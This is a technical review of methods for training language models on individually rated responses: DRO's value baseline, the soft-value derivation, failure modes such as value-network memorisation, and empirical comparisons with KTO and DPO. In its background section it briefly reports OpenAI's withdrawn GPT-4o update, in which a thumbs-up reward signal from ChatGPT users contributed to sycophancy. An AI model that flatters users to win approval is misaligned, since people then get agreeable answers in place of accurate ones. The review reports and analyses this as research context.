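# Training language models on individually rated responses: value baselines, advantage weighting and the comparison with DPO

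## Background: rated responses, reference models and the normalising term

Preference training uses judgements of a language model's responses to make good responses more likely. It follows pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons with a single classification loss and no separate reward model.

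Both approaches rely on comparisons, but much of the feedback people give is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Methods that learn from such ratings can pursue the same objective as DPO, but they must account for a number attached to each prompt that a trainer can ignore when using comparisons.

### Pairs and triplets

DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training code, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Single-response feedback instead consists of triplets (x, y, r), where x is a prompt, y is one response and r is its rating. The documentation's example of this format has the same prompt, the response "blue" and the label True. The rating can be binary or any other number, such as a score out of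 ten or the share of tests that a program passes.

The library automatically splits a pair into two triplets, one labelled True and the other False. The annotator judged only that one answer was worse than the other, but the label False marks it as bad. Triplets cannot be converted into pairs when each prompt has only one response, because there is no second response to compare.

Products generate triplets because a user typically asks a question, gets one answer, and occasionally reacts to it. To collect a pair, the product must write a second answer and the user must read both. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that this work generally falls to paid raters, and that it gets harder as models improve and both answers become strong. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, likewise describe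 binary labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Accounts from companies support this point, which one might otherwise discount a little because both papers propose a method for such labels.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but Meta has enough traffic that the team still built a training set of a million examples, each with one response and a label of 1 or 0. They raised the share of hearts in this set to 10%. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, withdrawn within days, included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Meta first fitted a reward model to the reactions, and OpenAI used the ratings as one of several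 signals in reinforcement learning. Neither account describes training a language model directly on logged triplets. The two cases show that the data exists in quantity and that companies train on it, but not which objective makes the best use of it.

Logged responses come from a data distribution, μ, which is whatever process wrote them, such as last month's model or a mixture of several models. Training on a fixed log is offline. It is also off-policy, meaning that the responses do not come from the current model.

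### The objective and its solution

Treat the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy πref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, of which developers keep a frozen copy. For each prompt x, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. The log-ratio measures how much more likely training has made a response. The temperature τ, which many papers write as β, sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward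 is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write the reward as τ log exp(r/τ) and merge the two terms:

E[r − τ log(π/πref)] = −τ E[log(π / (πref exp(r/τ)))].

The product πref exp(r/τ) takes each response's reference probability and scales it up according to its reward. These scaled values do not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function,

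Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ), over all responses y,

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*). The policy now appears only in the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* and the best attainable score is

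V*(x) = τ log Z(x).

This is the soft value of the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the whole result as one lemma and calls it classical. Zhang penalises divergence from the policy that generated the data rather than from a frozen starting model, but the algebra is the same. The soft value lies between the average reward of the reference policy's responses and the reward of the best one. It moves from the average towards the best as the temperature falls.

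Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the equation on which everything else depends:

r(x, y) − V*(x) = τ log(π*(y|x) / πref(y|x)).

The reward minus the soft value equals τ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model for a given response. This holds for each response separately, regardless of who or what wrote it, so training on previously logged responses may be possible. If V*(x) were known, every rated response would have an exact target for its log-ratio, and training would be ordinary regression.

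Z(x) is not known, because it is a sum over every possible response. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/τ) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so in principle it could be estimated by sampling. But the exponential lets a few rare, high-reward responses dominate the average. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and a temperature of 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take roughly 10^40 samples.

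In practice, methods replace V*(x) with a value baseline V(x), which may be learned, calculated or assumed. A response's advantage is its reward minus this baseline.

### Why two responses cancel the soft value and one does not

DPO gets round the problem by subtraction. Let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The rearranged equation holds for both:

r(x, y⁺) = τ log-ratio(y⁺) + V*(x)

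r(x, y⁻) = τ log-ratio(y⁻) + V*(x)

Subtract the second line from the first and V*(x) disappears, because it depends on the prompt alone. The difference in rewards is all that DPO needs. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Replacing the rewards with log-ratios gives the DPO loss for one pair:

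−log σ(τ log-ratio(y⁺) − τ log-ratio(y⁻)).

The DPO loss does not require the normalising term Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues also prove that omitting it is harmless in principle, because adding the same amount f(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

A single response gives only one equation, r(x, y) = τ log-ratio(y) + V*(x), so there is no second equation for the same prompt to subtract and cancel V*(x). The rating fixes only the sum of two unknown terms, one for how far the policy should move on this response and one for the soft value of the prompt. A thumbs-up is compatible with a large move and a low soft value, or with almost no move and a high soft value.

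Zhang considers the two natural ways to estimate V*(x) from the rated response itself and finds that both fail when a prompt has only one response. The first estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/τ) over the available responses. With one response the average is exp(r/τ), so the estimated soft value is r and the target log-ratio is zero whatever the rating was. The second centres the errors by subtracting their mean over all the responses to the prompt. With one response the mean equals the error, so the centred error is zero and there is no training signal. On Zhang's analysis, the normaliser for this kind of regression has to come from independent data or a learned predictor.

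If raters are half a point more generous on one topic, this adds f(x) = 0.5 to the reward for those prompts. The soft value rises by the same amount, so the correct targets do not change. If the baseline used in training does not rise with it, the extra half point is counted as response quality. Pairs of responses to the same prompt from the same rater are unaffected, because the half point cancels.

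### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Suppose τ = 1, the reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and the ratings have no noise. The reference policy assigns good responses 95% of its probability on an easy prompt and 5% on a hard one. The partition function is then 0.95e + 0.05 = 2.632 for the easy prompt and 0.05e + 0.95 = 1.086 for the hard prompt.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
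| Good responses under the reference policy | 95% | 5% |
| Soft value V* | 0.968 | 0.082 |
| Target log-ratio of a good response | +0.032 | +0.918 |
| Target log-ratio of a bad response | −0.968 | −0.082 |
| Good responses under the optimal policy | 98.1% | 12.5% |

How much a thumbs-up should change the policy depends heavily on the prompt. The optimal policy makes a good response only 1.03 times as likely as before on the easy prompt, where success was expected, but 2.5 times as likely on the hard prompt. For a thumbs-down, the larger change is on the easy prompt, where the probability of a bad response should fall to 38% of its former value, compared with 92% on the hard prompt.

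The distance between the good target and the bad target is 1 on both prompts. A method that trains on pairs therefore has the same goal in each case and doesn't need information about which prompt was easy. In theory, the absolute level of the log-ratios is still determined, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. But the loss on a logged pair constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, and Matrenok and colleagues note that methods of this type often lower the probability of both responses, including the preferred one. They count this in favour of absolute ratings, which give each response its own fixed target.

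That advantage depends on having the right target. Leaving out the soft value amounts to setting it to zero, so the target log-ratios become +1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones on every prompt. On the easy prompt, good responses would then need a total probability of 0.95e, or 258%. No policy can satisfy that, so the result of training will depend on which responses are in the log.

With binary rewards, the soft value V*(x) depends only on the temperature and on the reference policy's chance of giving a good response. At a known temperature, knowing V*(x) is therefore the same as knowing how easy the prompt is for the reference policy. A log with one rating per prompt records only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which isn't enough to determine whether that chance is 95% or 5%.

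### Learning, calculating or tolerating the leftover term

Some methods for single-response feedback learn V*(x), some calculate it, and some use an objective that tolerates an inexact value.

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), by Richemond and colleagues, learns the normalising term by training a second function V(x) alongside the policy until the two jointly satisfy the rearranged equation. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes work on GFlowNets (methods that teach a policy to produce outputs in proportion to their reward) in which other researchers trained an approximate partition function alongside the policy.

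For rated responses, DRO means direct reward optimisation, but the abbreviation more often stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one. That idea is unrelated to value baselines, but it has also been used in preference training. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies it to DPO, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) labels its loss L_DRO, the same symbol that Richemond and colleagues use for theirs.

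To calculate the normalising term Z(x), Matrenok and colleagues replace each raw reward score with its rank among the scores of responses sampled from the reference policy. These ranks have a known distribution, so Z(x) becomes a known constant, the same for every prompt. The method requires a person or model to score the extra samples, so a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is not enough.

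Two kinds of objective tolerate an inexact normalising term. The first, advantage-weighted regression, trains the model to imitate the logged responses, with more weight on better ones. Zhang observes that it aims at the same optimal policy; an error in the baseline changes how much a prompt counts in training but not the relative weights of good and bad responses to it. The second kind, which includes KTO (Ethayarajh and colleagues) and the related method BCO, classifies responses as good or bad by comparing τ times the log-ratio with a reference point. Their reference point is shared across prompts, so easy and hard prompts have the same threshold. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) treats KTO and BCO as the representative methods for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

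## Direct reward optimisation: fitting a policy and a value together

DRO fits the soft value of each prompt together with the policy. Richemond and colleagues take the equation r(x, y) − V*(x) = τ × log-ratio, put a trainable policy π and a trainable function V in place of the two optimal ones, and minimise half the mean square of the mismatch:

L(π, V) = ½ E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)))²].

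The average is over prompts in the log and responses from the data distribution μ. Each term needs only one triplet, and training never has to sample from the policy. The quantity inside the square is the residual, the part of the rating that V and the policy together do not yet account for. Richemond and colleagues tested a version called DRO-V, which uses a separate neural network for V because sharing one network between the policy and V did worse.

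### Why the loss has one optimum

Theorem 1 in their paper has two parts. The pair (π*, V*) minimises the loss, and no other pair does so if μ and πref have the same support, meaning that they give non-zero probability to the same responses. The proof is short:

1. The loss is an average of squares, so it cannot fall below zero.
2. At (π*, V*) every residual is zero, so the loss is zero and the pair is a minimum.
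3. Suppose another pair (π′, V′) also has zero loss. Its residual must be zero for every response that μ can produce, and under the support condition these are all the responses that πref can produce. Solving for the policy gives π′(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / exp(V′(x)/τ).
4. The probabilities π′(y|x) must sum to one, so exp(V′(x)/τ) equals the sum of πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all responses. That sum is Z(x). Hence V′ = V*, and then π′ = π*.

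The fourth step is the most important. No rating measures V directly. Instead, the requirement that the probabilities of all responses sum to one determines V.

The easy prompt from the previous section shows what goes wrong without the support condition. There, τ = 1 and the reference policy gives 95% of its probability to good responses, which have reward 1. Suppose that μ never produces a bad response. A zero loss then requires only that good responses have a total probability of 0.95 exp(1 − V), and bad responses take up the rest. The policy can therefore stay at 95% good responses (V = 1), fall to 35% (V = 2) or rise to 100% (V = 0.949), all with zero loss on the logged data.

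The support condition can fail even though a language model gives some probability to every string, because developers usually truncate the distribution when they sample. For instance, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, generated their training responses by choosing each token from at most the 16 most likely. Any finite log also covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. The theorem is best taken as showing that the loss has the right target given unlimited data and perfectly flexible networks.

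The proof also treats the rating as a fixed function of prompt and response, but two users may well disagree about the same answer. In that case the optimum is the one for the average rating, because the expected squared error is the variance of the rating, which training cannot change, plus the squared residual for the average rating. For thumbs data, the average rating is the share of thumbs-ups.

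### One training step

Write δ for the residual and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which changing a network's parameters raises a quantity fastest. V enters the residual with a coefficient of −1 and log π with a coefficient of −τ, while πref is frozen. Differentiating ½δ² for one triplet therefore gives

gradient for the value network: −δ ∇V(x)

gradient for the policy: −τ δ ∇log π(y|x).

Training moves against the gradient. A positive residual raises both V(x) and the probability of the response, and a negative one lowers both.

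Each step of DRO-V draws a batch of triplets, 32 in the experiments. For each triplet, it computes the log-probability of the response under the policy and the reference model, gets V(x) from the value network, computes the residual and updates both networks. With τ = 1 and a thumbs-up with reward 1, for example, if V(x) is 0.6 and the log-ratio is 0.1, the residual is 0.3, and the step makes the response more likely and raises V. If the log-ratio is already 0.5, the residual is −0.1, and the same thumbs-up makes the response slightly less likely because the log-ratio is above its target of 0.4, whereas plain imitation of well-rated responses would still make it more likely.

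Multiplying out the residual splits the policy gradient into two terms:

−τ [(r − V) ∇log π − (τ/2) ∇(log-ratio)²].

This closely resembles the policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here the responses come from logged data rather than the current policy, which changes the meaning of both the advantage term and the penalty.

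### Why the baseline must be right

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a baseline only reduces noise. Subtracting any V(x) from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero.

The same quantity averaged over μ is the gradient of E[log π(y|x)] on logged responses, the objective that supervised fine-tuning on the log maximises. If V(x) is too low by c, the update contains c times this gradient, which pushes the model to imitate the log regardless of the ratings. If V(x) is too high, the extra term pushes the model away from everything in the log. Richemond and colleagues therefore warn that dropping V, or replacing it with an arbitrary function of the prompt, biases the policy gradient.

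An example with two possible responses, A and B, shows the size of the effect. Both have reward 1, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and τ = 1. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference policy and V* is 1. Now suppose that 90% of the logged responses are A. With V = 1, every residual is zero at the reference policy, so training leaves it unchanged. With V fixed at 0, the policy that minimises the loss gives A a probability of 75.5%, only because A was more common in the log.

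Using logged responses also changes the penalty. When responses are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of half the squared log-ratio equals the gradient of the KL divergence. This doesn't hold for logged responses, because the average weights each response by how often μ produced it. If the policy comes to favour a response that never appears in the log, that response adds a lot to the KL divergence but nothing to the squared penalty.

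The trained model can therefore drift further from the reference model than one would expect from τ. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, tracked the KL divergence while they trained several models with DRO. It stayed fairly low on a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 but kept growing on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, most of all on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The form of the penalty cannot fully explain this growth, because their own method uses the same squared penalty on the same data and its divergence stayed under control. The two methods obtain the baseline differently, and Faye and colleagues attribute the growth to DRO's joint training of policy and value.

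### The 1/τ rescaling and a discrepancy in Algorithm 1

Before each update, DRO-V multiplies the policy gradient by 1/τ:

−[(r − V) ∇log π − (τ/2) ∇(log-ratio)²].

This changes the size of the policy's steps without changing the optimum. Richemond and colleagues report that it worked better, and suggest that the original loss is badly conditioned because it is not equally sensitive to the two networks. The reported benefit is a little puzzling, because their optimiser, AdaFactor, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which should cancel most of any constant factor. Performance was also not very sensitive to the relative speed of the two networks. When they varied the value network's learning rate fifty-fold and held the policy's fixed, the win rate over the starting model ranged only from 76.8% to 79.1%.

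The paper's Algorithm 1 has ½ where the rescaled equation has τ/2. The two agree only at τ = 1, the setting used for DRO-V's main results. With ½, the policy update stops when the log-ratio equals r − V, whatever the temperature, while the value update still moves V toward the point where τ times the log-ratio equals r − V. The derivation supports τ/2. Richemond and colleagues do not state which form their code used, so it is somewhat unclear what their experiments at other temperatures tested.

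### How an error in V reaches the policy

In practice V is never exactly right. Proposition 1 bounds the damage. Hold V fixed at some imperfect function, train the policy until the loss is as low as it can go, and call the result π_V. For any policy π, let V^π(x) be the average of r − τ × log-ratio over responses from μ, which is the best baseline for that policy. Then for every response

|log(π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/τ) max |(V^π_V(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

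where the maximum is over all responses to the prompt.

The bound comes from the constraint on probabilities. With the wrong V, the residuals cannot all be zero, because the resulting probabilities would not sum to one. Minimising the loss under that constraint leaves each response with a residual of

(π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)) × (V^π_V(x) − V(x)).

The largest leftover errors fall on responses that the policy favours and the log lacks.

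The bound is zero if the baseline is correct or if the policy matches the data distribution. In the second case the baseline does not matter, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the bound depends on the product of the baseline's error and the policy's mismatch with the data distribution. In the example with responses A and B, the bound allows an error of 2.03 in the log-probability, and the largest actual error is 0.71, so the bound holds but is loose.

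The bound becomes much looser when π makes a logged response much more likely than μ did, because the second factor has no upper limit. If π makes the response very rare, the factor approaches 1 and has little effect. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. If π gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than μ does, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. With τ = 1, an error of 0.01 in V would then permit an error of more than 300 in the log-probability, which is too large for the bound to be useful. A low temperature loosens the bound further through the factor 2/τ. Proposition 1 therefore gives a meaningful guarantee for training on recent outputs of a similar model but almost none for training on an old log from a very different one, although the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

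The proposition also implies that if the soft value is the same for every prompt, one shared baseline recovers the optimal policy, so a single number could replace the value network.

### The 2024 comparison with KTO

Richemond and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses to each prompt and a numerical score for each response. They split it into triplets of prompt, response and score, and normalised the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their models were two instruction-tuned versions of T5, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older model family in which one part of the network encodes the prompt and another generates the response. They used Google's PaLM 2 to judge which of two responses to a prompt was more helpful.

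| Win rate of the first over the second | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V over the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

KTO thus won 36.6% of the direct comparisons at the smaller size and 42.5% at the larger. These results have a standard deviation of about one point across five sets of 1,000 test prompts, so chance does not plausibly explain DRO-V's lead. But the lead was considerably narrower at the larger size, falling from 11.4 points to 3.3 when both methods were compared with the starting model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially because the larger model trained for half as many steps.

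They also varied the temperature on the smaller model:

| Win rate over the starting model | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

DRO-V was trained on normalised scores, so its temperatures can be interpreted in terms of standard deviations. For two responses whose scores differ by one standard deviation, the optimal policy at τ = 1 multiplies their relative probability by e, about 2.7. The factor is 1.22 at τ = 5 and 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so it is unsurprising that the lowest temperature did worst.

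The main comparison used the best of three temperatures for KTO and the default of 1.0 for DRO-V. This was fair to KTO, and with the 770M model even DRO-V's worst temperature beat KTO's best. But KTO did best at the highest temperature tested, so it may do better at a higher one, and the larger model reused the temperatures chosen on the smaller one. Richemond and colleagues report no search over KTO's other settings.

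The data matters more, because DRO-V trained on the full score of each response, while KTO needs a binary label. To produce one, Richemond and colleagues marked a response as good if its score was above the average of its training batch. This discards the difference between a slightly good response and an excellent one. A batch also mixes prompts, so the best available answer to a hard prompt could count as bad, and a response near the average could change its label from one batch to the next. DRO-V may have won because of its objective, its richer data, or both. Training DRO-V on the same binary labels would have helped to separate these explanations. Without that run, the experiment does not test DRO-V on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the use that motivates the paper.

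The judge is another weak point, because model judges often favour longer responses. In nearly all the examples that the paper prints, DRO-V's response is longer than KTO's. When asked whether a book review is good or bad, for example, KTO answers "Good Review", while DRO-V writes a long paragraph that calls the reviewer's overall sentiment ambivalent. The paper gives neither average lengths nor a win rate corrected for length. The experiment also has no DPO baseline, though UltraFeedback's multiple responses would have made pairs easy to construct, so it cannot show what a developer gains or loses by training without pairs.

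### Later tests on larger models

Ji and colleagues supply the missing binary labels and DPO baseline, but for mathematics rather than conversation. They sampled 20 solutions to each training problem from models of about 7 billion parameters and marked each solution right or wrong. DRO and KTO trained on the individual labels, and DPO trained on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Rejection sampling, the simplest baseline, fine-tunes the model only on the correct solutions. The table gives accuracy when the model always chooses its most likely next token. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH is harder.

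| Model and test | Start | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemma, MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2, MATH | 53.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (long reasoning), GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (long reasoning), MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 66.9 |

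DRO beat KTO in five of the six rows, by a wide margin on Gemma. This is better evidence for the objective than the 2024 experiment, since both methods trained on the same labels. However, the tuning favoured DRO, because Ji and colleagues searched over five temperatures and six combinations of learning rates for it but ran KTO with the settings chosen for DPO.

Neither DRO nor DPO is consistently better. DPO leads in four rows of the table. When the models sampled their answers instead, DRO led in four of the six comparisons, and DPO led in the other two, both on Qwen2. On the long-reasoning model, rejection sampling tied with DPO in the GSM8K row of the table and beat both methods on every other measure. DRO also took longer to train, at about six hours on the two smaller jobs compared with four for DPO and KTO, as expected since it also trains a value network.

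There is less later evidence on conversational data. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) tested DRO on a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with data about helpfulness and harmlessness. DRO and DPO both reached a narrower range of rewards than the paper's own method, also called ShiQ, and an earlier method that trains on pairs with scores. Two of the ShiQ researchers had also worked on DRO, so hostility to DRO is unlikely to explain the result.

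Faye and colleagues come closest to a replication, using UltraFeedback, Flan-T5 models and three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each baseline only with their own method, so the baselines can be compared with each other only indirectly. On LLaMA-3-8B with held-out UltraFeedback prompts, their method won 89.5% of comparisons against DRO, 90.2% against KTO and 89.1% against a supervised fine-tuned model, so the three baselines look nearly equal. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the corresponding figures were 58.1%, 62.4% and 78.8%, which puts DRO clearly ahead of the fine-tuned model and somewhat ahead of KTO. It is unclear why DRO's advantage would disappear on the kind of prompt used for training. They also fixed τ at 1.0 for every method, which was the worst setting for KTO in the 2024 sweep.

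Matrenok and colleagues minimise the same squared error with a calculated baseline. They compared their method with three pairwise methods but not with DRO. None of the tests of DRO used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, and all of them used datasets with more than one response to a prompt.

Other researchers have applied the joint fit of policy and value to multi-step reasoning, where V estimates how well a partly written answer will turn out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) describes one such method, OREO. Ji and colleagues propose another, DQO, which reduces to DRO when the whole response is treated as a single step. DQO beat DRO on every test they report. It also corrects for off-policy data by giving more weight to logged responses that are more likely under the current policy. Removing this weighting from the policy's loss lowered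 accuracy on GSM8K by at least 3.8 points. The weighting would not change the optimum if the networks could fit every residual exactly, so its large effect suggests that real training stays well short of the perfect fit that Theorem 1 describes.

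## What the value baseline does, and what one response per prompt can teach it

By Theorem 1, each prompt has exactly one correct baseline, its soft value. But a value network takes memory and training time, so a developer might want to use a single number for every prompt instead. The easy and hard prompts from the background section show the errors this would cause. They also show why a value network trained on a log with one response per prompt may do no better.

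### One number for every prompt

In that example, with τ = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives good responses 95% of its probability on the easy prompt and 5% on the hard one. If it also generated the logged responses, and the log contains the two prompts equally often, the average rating is 0.5, which makes 0.5 the natural constant baseline. Every good response then has a target log-ratio of +0.5, and every bad one has −0.5.

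| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good response: correct target | +0.032 | +0.918 |
| Good response: target with V = 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bad response: correct target | −0.968 | −0.082 |
| Bad response: target with V = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of implied probabilities with V = 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.66 |

The last row multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its target and sums the results. For the easy prompt this is 0.95 exp(0.5) + 0.05 exp(−0.5) = 1.60, and for the hard prompt it is 0.05 exp(0.5) + 0.95 exp(−0.5) = 0.66. The correct targets give a sum of exactly 1. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so no policy can meet the constant-baseline targets on either prompt.

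In this example, a baseline that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. On the easy prompt, where the baseline is too low, the target probabilities sum to more than 100%, so the policy cannot meet them all. With the log described above, the loss is lowest when 97.6% of responses are good, quite close to the optimal 98.1%. On the hard prompt, where the baseline is too high, the targets sum to only 66%. Because the loss weights each response by how often it appears in the log, the policy can meet nearly every target and put the remaining 34% on responses that are rare or absent in the log, adding almost nothing to the loss. Those responses may be good or bad.

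The error also affects individual updates. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the residual is the rating minus the baseline. A thumbs-up on the easy prompt therefore produces an update about 16 times as large as it should be, and a thumbs-down on the hard prompt produces one about six times as large.

Setting the baseline to zero, which means regressing the scaled log-ratio directly on the reward, is a special case of the same mistake. *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leads to a suboptimal policy.

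### A value network can memorise the ratings

The sums of 1.60 and 0.66 count every possible response. A log with one response per prompt contains only one term of each sum, and a policy can meet a single target by taking a little probability from responses outside the log. For such a prompt, the DRO loss is zero whenever

V(x) + τ × log-ratio(y) = r(x, y).

Suppose the easy prompt's only logged response has a thumbs-up. The loss is zero for the correct solution, V = 0.968 with a log-ratio of 0.032, but also for V = 0.5 with a log-ratio of 0.5 and for V = 1 with a log-ratio of zero. In the last case, the value network has copied the rating and the policy has not changed.

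The same substitution works for the whole log at once. If every prompt has one response, setting V(x) = r(x, y) and π = πref makes the loss zero, so the policy has nothing to learn once the value network has memorised the ratings. Richemond and colleagues do not discuss this solution, but it follows from their loss.

If training treats each prompt in isolation, the solution it reaches depends on the relative speed of the value network and the policy, because both move to reduce the same residual. If V(x) moves three times as far per step as τ times the log-ratio, the value network removes three quarters of the initial residual and the policy removes the rest. Starting from V(x) = 0.5, a thumbs-up ends with V(x) = 0.875 and a scaled log-ratio of 0.125. These values depend on the learning rates and gradient sizes, not on how easy the prompt is.

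The method can still learn by generalising across prompts. Imagine 1,000 different prompts, each as easy as the first and similar enough that the value network gives them nearly the same output. Each has one logged response, so in effect they act as one prompt with 1,000 responses, of which 950 have a thumbs-up. The network can no longer match each rating individually. With an unchanged policy, its best single output is 0.95, which leaves residuals of +0.05 on good responses and −0.95 on bad ones. If the bad responses have something in common that the policy can detect, training will make them less likely, and the best value for V will rise from 0.95 to the correct 0.968 as this happens.

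The value network must distinguish easy prompts from hard ones without fitting each prompt separately. If it can't distinguish them, it repeats the errors of the constant baseline, and training penalizes responses for the difficulty of their prompts. If it fits each prompt separately, it attributes the quality of the response to the prompt. A thumbs-down can reflect a hard prompt or a bad answer, and with one response per prompt, only data from other prompts can help distinguish the two.

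This is consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns the expected loss over all possible responses, not the loss on a finite log. The memorising solution has zero loss on the log but not on a fresh response to the same prompt. On the easy prompt, its expected loss on a fresh response is 0.0475, twice that of an unchanged policy with V = 0.95, while the optimal pair has a loss of zero. Memorisation is therefore ordinary overfitting, but it is harder to notice because a log with one response per prompt has no second response to check against. Developers could instead compare the value network's errors on training prompts with its errors on held-out prompts.

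A closely related argument predates preference training for language models. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which a system sees a context, takes one action and learns only that action's reward. The paper compares two logs of a problem with two possible actions. The first log records an action chosen at random in each context, and the second records the opposite action. The best policy is the same for both logs, but a large model that fits a standard policy objective exactly will learn a different policy from each, because it scores best on that objective by repeating or avoiding whichever action was logged. Predicting the reward of each action avoids this problem, since a single set of predictions is correct for both logs.

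DRO's objective can be stable or unstable, depending on the baseline. V(x) plus the scaled log-ratio predicts the reward. If V is exactly right, one policy fits every possible choice of logged response, and the objective is stable in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' sense. It loses this stability if V memorises the training data, because V then changes with the logged response.

Their remedy for policy objectives is a baseline that only the best action's reward exceeds, but they warn that finding one is generally as difficult as learning the reward of every action. They note an exception when one action has reward 1 and all others have 0, because any constant between 0 and 1 then works. This fits classification, where there is one right label, but not conversation, where many different answers could earn a thumbs-up.

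### What UltraFeedback can and cannot test

UltraFeedback, the dataset in the original DRO experiments, has four responses per prompt rather than one. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, producing 255,864 responses. Richemond and colleagues note that several of their triplets may share a prompt.

Having four responses per prompt greatly limits what a value network can absorb. Since V(x) depends only on the prompt, the most it can memorise is the average of the ratings for that prompt. With k independent ratings, the expected share of the within-prompt variance that remains for the policy to explain is (k − 1)/k. This is zero for one response, half for two, 75% for four and 95% for the 20 solutions per problem that Ji and colleagues sampled for their mathematics experiments. Both datasets therefore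 prevent DRO from fitting the ratings simply by memorising them in the value network, but a log of user reactions often would not.

The scores in UltraFeedback also depend on comparisons between responses. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses to a prompt together to keep its standards consistent, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer. Splitting the data into triplets puts each response in a separate training example, but its score was still influenced by the other three.

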